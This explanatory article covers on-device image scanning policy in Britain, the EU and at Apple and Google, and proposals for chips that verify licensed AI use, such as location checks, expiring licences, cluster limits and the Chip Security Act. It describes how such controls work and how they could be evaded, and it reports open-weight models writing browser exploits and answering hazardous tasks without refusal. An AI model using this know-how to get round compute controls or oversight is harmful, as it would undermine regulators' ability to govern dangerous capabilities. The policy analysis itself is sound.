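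Google added similar warnings to Google Messages in 2025, on by default for users under 18 and optional for adults. Google says the phone classifies the images itself and sends the company neither the images nor the results. Some Android owners first learned of the feature when they found that Google had installed SafetyCore, the component behind it, on their phones without a prominent announcement. GrapheneOS's developers, who rarely defend Google, pointed out that SafetyCore classifies images for apps and reports nothing to anyone.

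These features differ from Apple's abandoned 2021 plan in what happens after detection, which matters more than where the scanning takes place. If the phone wrongly flags a picture of a sand dune, it only blurs the picture. A false report to a company can do far more harm. In 2022 the New York Times described a father in San Francisco who had photographed his toddler's infected groin for a doctor. Google's cloud system, which tries to find new abuse images as well as known ones, flagged the photos. Google closed his account and kept it closed after the police had cleared him. Apple's system would have ignored those photos because they weren't on any list of known abuse images, but the case shows that a human reviewer is an imperfect safeguard.

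### Britain's plan to block nude images

The British government wants Apple and Google to block nude images across the whole device for children, instead of blurring them. On 8 June 2026 it published *New plans to stop children taking, sharing or viewing nude images*, which gave the companies three months to act. Apple had recently introduced age checks for iPhone users in Britain and turned on its safety features for everyone not verified as over 18, but those features did not cover the camera, other companies' messaging apps or search.

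On 8 September the minister responsible, Lisa Nandy, told Parliament that both companies had made significant commitments, including progress on blocking images, but not enough of them (*Lisa Nandy's statement on protecting children online*). The government promised legislation, and DCMS's *UK to have world's strongest online child safety laws* (2026) gives the principles behind it. It must be impossible for anyone under 18 to take, view or send a nude image in any app, the filter must be on without parents having to do anything, and only an adult who passes a robust age check may switch it off. The department will reconsider the need for a law if companies do all this themselves, and it gave no date for a bill.

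| Design | What the phone looks for | What leaves the phone | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's 2021 plan | Copies of known abuse images | An encrypted voucher with each uploaded photo | Anyone who stops using iCloud Photos |
| Apple's and Google's warnings | Nudity, in certain apps | Nothing | Adults for themselves, and usually parents for a child |
| Britain's proposal | Nudity anywhere on the device | Nothing, if the government's conditions hold | Adults who pass an age check |

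Supporters of blocking argue that it works before an image exists. In a typical sextortion case, a criminal posing as a girl persuades a teenage boy to send a nude picture, then threatens to show it to his friends. Any remedy after he sends it comes late, because the criminal already has the picture. The National Crime Agency supports the plan because device controls act at a different stage of the crime from controls on platforms. According to DCMS, the Report Remove service, which helps children get images of themselves taken down, received 19 reports of sextortion in 2022 and 394 in 2025. Greater awareness of the service may explain some of that twentyfold increase, but probably not all of it.

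Ministers have relied heavily on a less clear figure from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes abuse material. Nandy told Parliament that children had made 91% of "these images". Her department's announcement says that 91% of reports in 2024 contained self-generated content, which is a different claim because one report can concern many images. The charity's reports also cover material worldwide, but a British law would affect only phones in Britain.

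False alarms would be common, because a camera has to block or allow each picture without waiting for 30 matches. Suppose five million children each take or receive ten pictures a day, and the model wrongly blocks 1 ordinary picture in 1,000. That makes 50,000 wrong blocks a day. Most would be trivial, though a 16-year-old trying to show a doctor a rash would need another way to do it. Wrong blocks wouldn't lead to investigations, because the government also requires companies to collect no data.

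That condition addresses much of the concern in *Bugs in Our Pockets*, which was chiefly about surveillance. *UK will force Apple and Google to block nude images for kids* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that privacy experts still regard the plan as on-device scanning. An update can add a new category to a model that examines every picture on a phone, just as the list could have gained new entries, and a later government might want some results reported. The proposal would leave such changes to the law and the vendor, and the owner could not prevent them. An adult who passed the age check would have to trust that the scanning was actually off.

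The age check changes who can override the phone's controls. In California, a parent decides what the phone reports about a child. Under the British principles, a parent can't switch off the filter for a 17-year-old, and an adult without an accepted document or credit card would have a phone with a child's restrictions.

The word "impossible" also affects owners, because people could avoid the filter by installing an operating system without it. A strict law would therefore have to cover GrapheneOS or discourage phones that let people install it. The June announcement said legislation might reach operating-system providers and retailers, and SafeToNet, a company that sells blocking software, recommends "tamperproof" safeguards. Ministers haven't said how they would treat systems that volunteers write. California addressed that question with an exemption only after Linux developers objected,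 and a similar exemption in Britain would be harder to reconcile with the stated aim.

### Where the European proposal stands

In 2022 the European Commission proposed letting authorities order messaging services to search for abuse material, including in end-to-end encrypted conversations. Because the services cannot read those conversations, the search would have had to take place on users' devices, before encryption or after decryption. Opponents called the proposal Chat Control.

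By late 2026, negotiators for the EU's governments and Parliament had provisionally excluded encrypted messages from the proposed Chat Control law, according to anoni.net's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). If that exclusion holds, scanning on the device should also fall outside the law's scope. Meanwhile, companies can choose to scan unencrypted messages under a temporary regulation adopted in July and valid until 3 April 2028.

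The remaining dispute is over how far voluntary scanning may go. At least nine governments want companies to be allowed to look for known images, new images and attempts by adults to groom children. The last two would depend on AI that judges unfamiliar material, as Google's system did with the father's photos. Parliament wants to allow searches only for known images, aimed at particular users and approved beforehand. Rudl (2026) reported in November, in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*, that the governments were apparently considering bypassing Parliament's negotiating team.

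Nearly 600 scientists signed an open letter against the plans, according to a campaigner's account, *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026). *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) reported on 2 December, six days before the talks were due to end, that the two sides still disagreed on important points. If they reach no deal, the temporary regulation, which also excludes end-to-end encrypted messages, continues.

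## Proposals for chips and devices that check whether an AI use is licensed

Governments can regulate the AI built into phones because companies supply and update it. But no company controls how someone uses an open-weight model after downloading it. If a man asks a chatbot to help him attack a hospital's network, the company that runs it can refuse and close his account, but nobody can do either if he uses an open-weight model on his own computer. Some researchers have therefore focused on hardware, because every model needs chips and only a few companies make the best ones.

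### How far open-weight models trail

In late 2026, open-weight models are about half a year behind the best closed models at hacking. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The Decoder reported that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, matched a closed Anthropic model from February on one set of 70 tasks. In October, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the hacking gap at six to seven months in *Open-weight models*. It found an average gap of four months in general ability since January.

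Hacking requires little more than a computer, so a model's score on hacking tests is a fairly direct indication of the harm it could do. Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3 could write working attacks on Firefox for roughly $1,000 each by studying security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users.

The evidence on biology is weaker. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that tests by the nonprofit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 a few months behind leading closed models on hacking and on biology that could be used for medicine or weapons. GLM-5.2 did not refuse any of the tasks. A good score on the biology tests does not show that a beginner could make a pathogen, because that also takes a laboratory and practical skill.

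### What a chip could check

The detailed proposals concern the specialised chips in data centres. One would check a chip's location. As in remote attestation, the chip signs and returns a random number, but here the server also times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a server in Singapore gets its reply within 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 400 kilometres away. A reply from Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, would take at least 38 milliseconds. Network delays make the estimate less precise. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to distinguish Singapore from Shanghai, but not to identify the building that houses the chip.

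*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposes a security module on the chip that blocks it from working without a current operating licence. If licences lasted 90 days and a smuggler took a chip on day 10, it would stop working 80 days later, even if nobody had noticed the theft. CNAS argues that export bans have to be very broad to work, which hurts American firms and pushes buyers towards other suppliers. A government that can cut off diverted chips has less reason to restrict sales.

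A third kind of check limits how many chips can work together. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips that could verify how a cluster is configured and, where regulations allow, enforce a maximum size. Training the largest models takes many thousands of connected chips, so a limit of 256 would prevent those training runs without affecting most university research.

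| Check | What it does | Effect on someone running an open-weight model at home |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Reports roughly where a chip is | None, unless someone acts on the report |
| Expiring licence | Stops a chip that gets no renewal | Stops everything the chip does, if it is a licensed type |
| Cluster limit | Stops too many chips from working together | None, since running a model takes far fewer chips than training it |

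*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a design to combine such checks. It would seal the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor, which could enforce a set of rules and send signed reports that only the intended recipient could decrypt. A regulator could confirm that a company had followed a rule without seeing the company's model. The guarantee processor might need an update about every three months, and would block the AI chip without one. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes ways to build this, including equipment that owners could add to existing AI chips.

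### Who would sign

The party that signs licences can stop a chip by declining to renew its licence, and the party that signs updates can change the rules. The work on flexible guarantees therefore considers arrangements that need several parties' consent.

Suppose the guarantee processor accepts an update only if any three of five organisations have signed it. If each has a 2% chance of losing its key to a thief in a given year, a system with one key holder has a 1 in 50 chance of failing that year. With five holders, the chance that at least three lose their keys is

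*10 × 0.02³ × 0.98² + 5 × 0.02⁴ × 0.98 + 0.02⁵ ≈ 0.00008*

or about 1 in 13,000. This assumes that the thefts are independent. A government that could order three of the holders to sign would defeat the purpose, so they would need to be in different countries.

Sharing the keys works less well when chips need regular renewal. If all five organisations must sign, none can impose a new rule alone, but any one of them can stop every chip by not signing for three months. Chips could instead keep running under the old rules whenever the organisations disagreed. This would protect owners from a deadlock but make it harder to cut off a smuggled chip.

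In January 2025, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, suggested a way to limit abuse. Large-scale AI hardware would need signatures from three international bodies every week, and the same signatures would work for every machine. The three bodies could therefore agree to pause all the hardware in an emergency, but couldn't single out one owner.

### The Chip Security Act

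The closest US bill, the Chip Security Act, is much milder than these proposals. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on 26 March 2026. The text filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exports of the advanced chips the bill covers. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks on whether someone has illegally diverted a chip.

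That mechanism does not have to be in the chip. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's definition, which also accepts periodic on-site audits and leaves the choice to the Commerce Department. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that an audit announced in advance gives a smuggler time to prepare. The Act would not apply to chips that stay in the United States, and it would require a way to detect diversion, not to check what anyone runs on the chips. The Congressional Budget Office (2026), in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act*, expected the Act to cost the government about $12 million through 2031, not counting chip makers' costs.

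The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip makers including Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, later said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately they could meet the requirements. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

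On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the Act and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed. The Act is not yet law, but its chances are good because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

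### Nvidia, China and the kill switch

An early version of the bill left room for remote kill switches, according to a press report quoted in Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips*. Nvidia replied in August 2025 with *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which argued that hackers could find and use any built-in way to disable a chip. Nvidia's processors run in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars as well as in data centres.

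Nvidia compared the idea to the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993 to encrypt communications while still letting officials decrypt them. Researchers soon found flaws in it. The comparison is inexact, since a stolen licensing key would let a thief stop chips or keep them running, not read messages, but stopping a hospital's scanners would still be dangerous. Nvidia's list of equipment is a better argument against putting the control in every chip than against putting it in the few types that train large models.

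China's internet regulator, the CAC, had already raised the suspicion that such controls existed when it summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia says its chips contain no back doors. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* warns that buyers in Asia, the Middle East and parts of Europe may look elsewhere if they associate American chips with built-in enforcement. CNAS hoped on-chip controls would prevent that loss of customers. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported that China also objected when Congress moved to add the three bills to the defence package.

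Nvidia has since accepted one form of checking. Its Fleet Intelligence software, which reports the identity and approximate location of chips, began in 2025 as an optional tool for customers. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to use the tool, but gave no start date. Three days later, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China.

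Fleet Intelligence reports on a chip but doesn't switch it off, so the announcement is consistent with Nvidia's opposition to kill switches. It is harder to reconcile with the company's insistence in 2025 that such software should work with the user's consent, because a cloud company that must accept tracking to get chips can refuse only by not buying them.

### Whether the argument reaches PCs and phones

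The best-known proposals cover only data centres. Buterin explicitly excluded consumer hardware, and Nvidia described its tracking software as a tool for companies' fleets, not for consumers, according to Location Business News' *Nvidia Introduces Opt-In Software to Track and Manage AI GPU Fleets*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects advanced AI to kill everyone unless governments stop its development, came closer to including consumer devices in Time magazine in 2023. He called for governments to track all sales of GPUs, the processors that run most AI, which would include the graphics cards in gaming PCs. But tracking sales would not check what owners run on their cards.

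There is a serious argument for extending licensing from data-centre chips to home computers. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models able to run on a single consumer graphics card match the best closed models within about a year. If that continues, licensing only data-centre chips would delay dangerous abilities from reaching home computers but not prevent it. The most capable open-weight models are still too big for most home computers. Storing a trillion parameters at four bits each takes 500 gigabytes, while a good phone has perhaps 16 gigabytes of memory. A criminal who wants the best open-weight model today will probably need rented chips or several expensive machines.

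Personal devices are also far more numerous. Fleet Intelligence covers just over 100,000 chips, and Google counted three billion active Android devices in 2021. A licensing system that wrongly refused one device in 10,000 every three months would stop about 10 of those chips, whose owners have engineers and a contract with the supplier. It would also stop 300,000 Android devices, some while their owners were trying to call an ambulance.

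A milder check would block only unlicensed AI, but a chip can't easily recognise AI because games, photo editing and language models all use much the same arithmetic. The chip also can't tell the user's purpose from the arithmetic, since a student revising for an exam and a poisoner may ask a model the same question about toxins. In practice, the licence would have to cover the model instead of the use, and someone would have to keep a list of approved models.

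A vet in a mountain village might adapt an open-weight model to her own case notes and run it on the clinic's PC, because the connection is poor and the notes are private. The adapted model's fingerprint would not be on any approved list, like the home-made Linux kernel that fails a bank's check. Getting it approved might cost more than the PC. Even with an approved model, she would depend on a licence server, although one attraction of open-weight models, according to The Decoder, is that a provider can't change them or shut them down.

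Her PC is also several years old, and no one will seal a guarantee processor into it. A government could exempt old machines, but that would leave most computers outside the rule for years. It could instead have operating systems do the checking, but then it would also need PCs that start only approved operating systems. PC owners could no longer turn off Secure Boot or add their own keys, freedoms that Linux users fought for in 2011.

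The keys to an operating-system licence check would be worth far more than those for a few hundred thousand data-centre chips, because a thief could hold a country's computers to ransom. The PC industry has already let one Secure Boot key leak. Governments would want the keys too. The approved list would begin by excluding models that help with weapons and hacking, but a government that already decides what phone assistants may say could use it to remove any model that answers questions about a massacre. In 2002, Ross Anderson made much the same prediction about trusted computing.

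Device licensing would also arrive too late to control the AI abilities that worry people now. Chip makers would need years to design the hardware, and owners would need years to replace their machines, while open-weight models trail closed ones by months.

If a closed model finds a new kind of software flaw, defenders with early access have roughly four to seven months to repair their systems before an open-weight model can do the same. Browser makers could shorten the delay between publishing a fix and delivering it, which GLM 5.3 exploited. Developers can remove dangerous biology from the training data and test a model before releasing its weights.

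Governments can also regulate the outside services that a dangerous plan needs. The Commerce Department's new rules on remote access cover people who rent powerful chips over the internet. Companies that make DNA to order can check each sequence and customer, and refuse a dangerous order whether the design came from a licensed model, an unlicensed one or a textbook.
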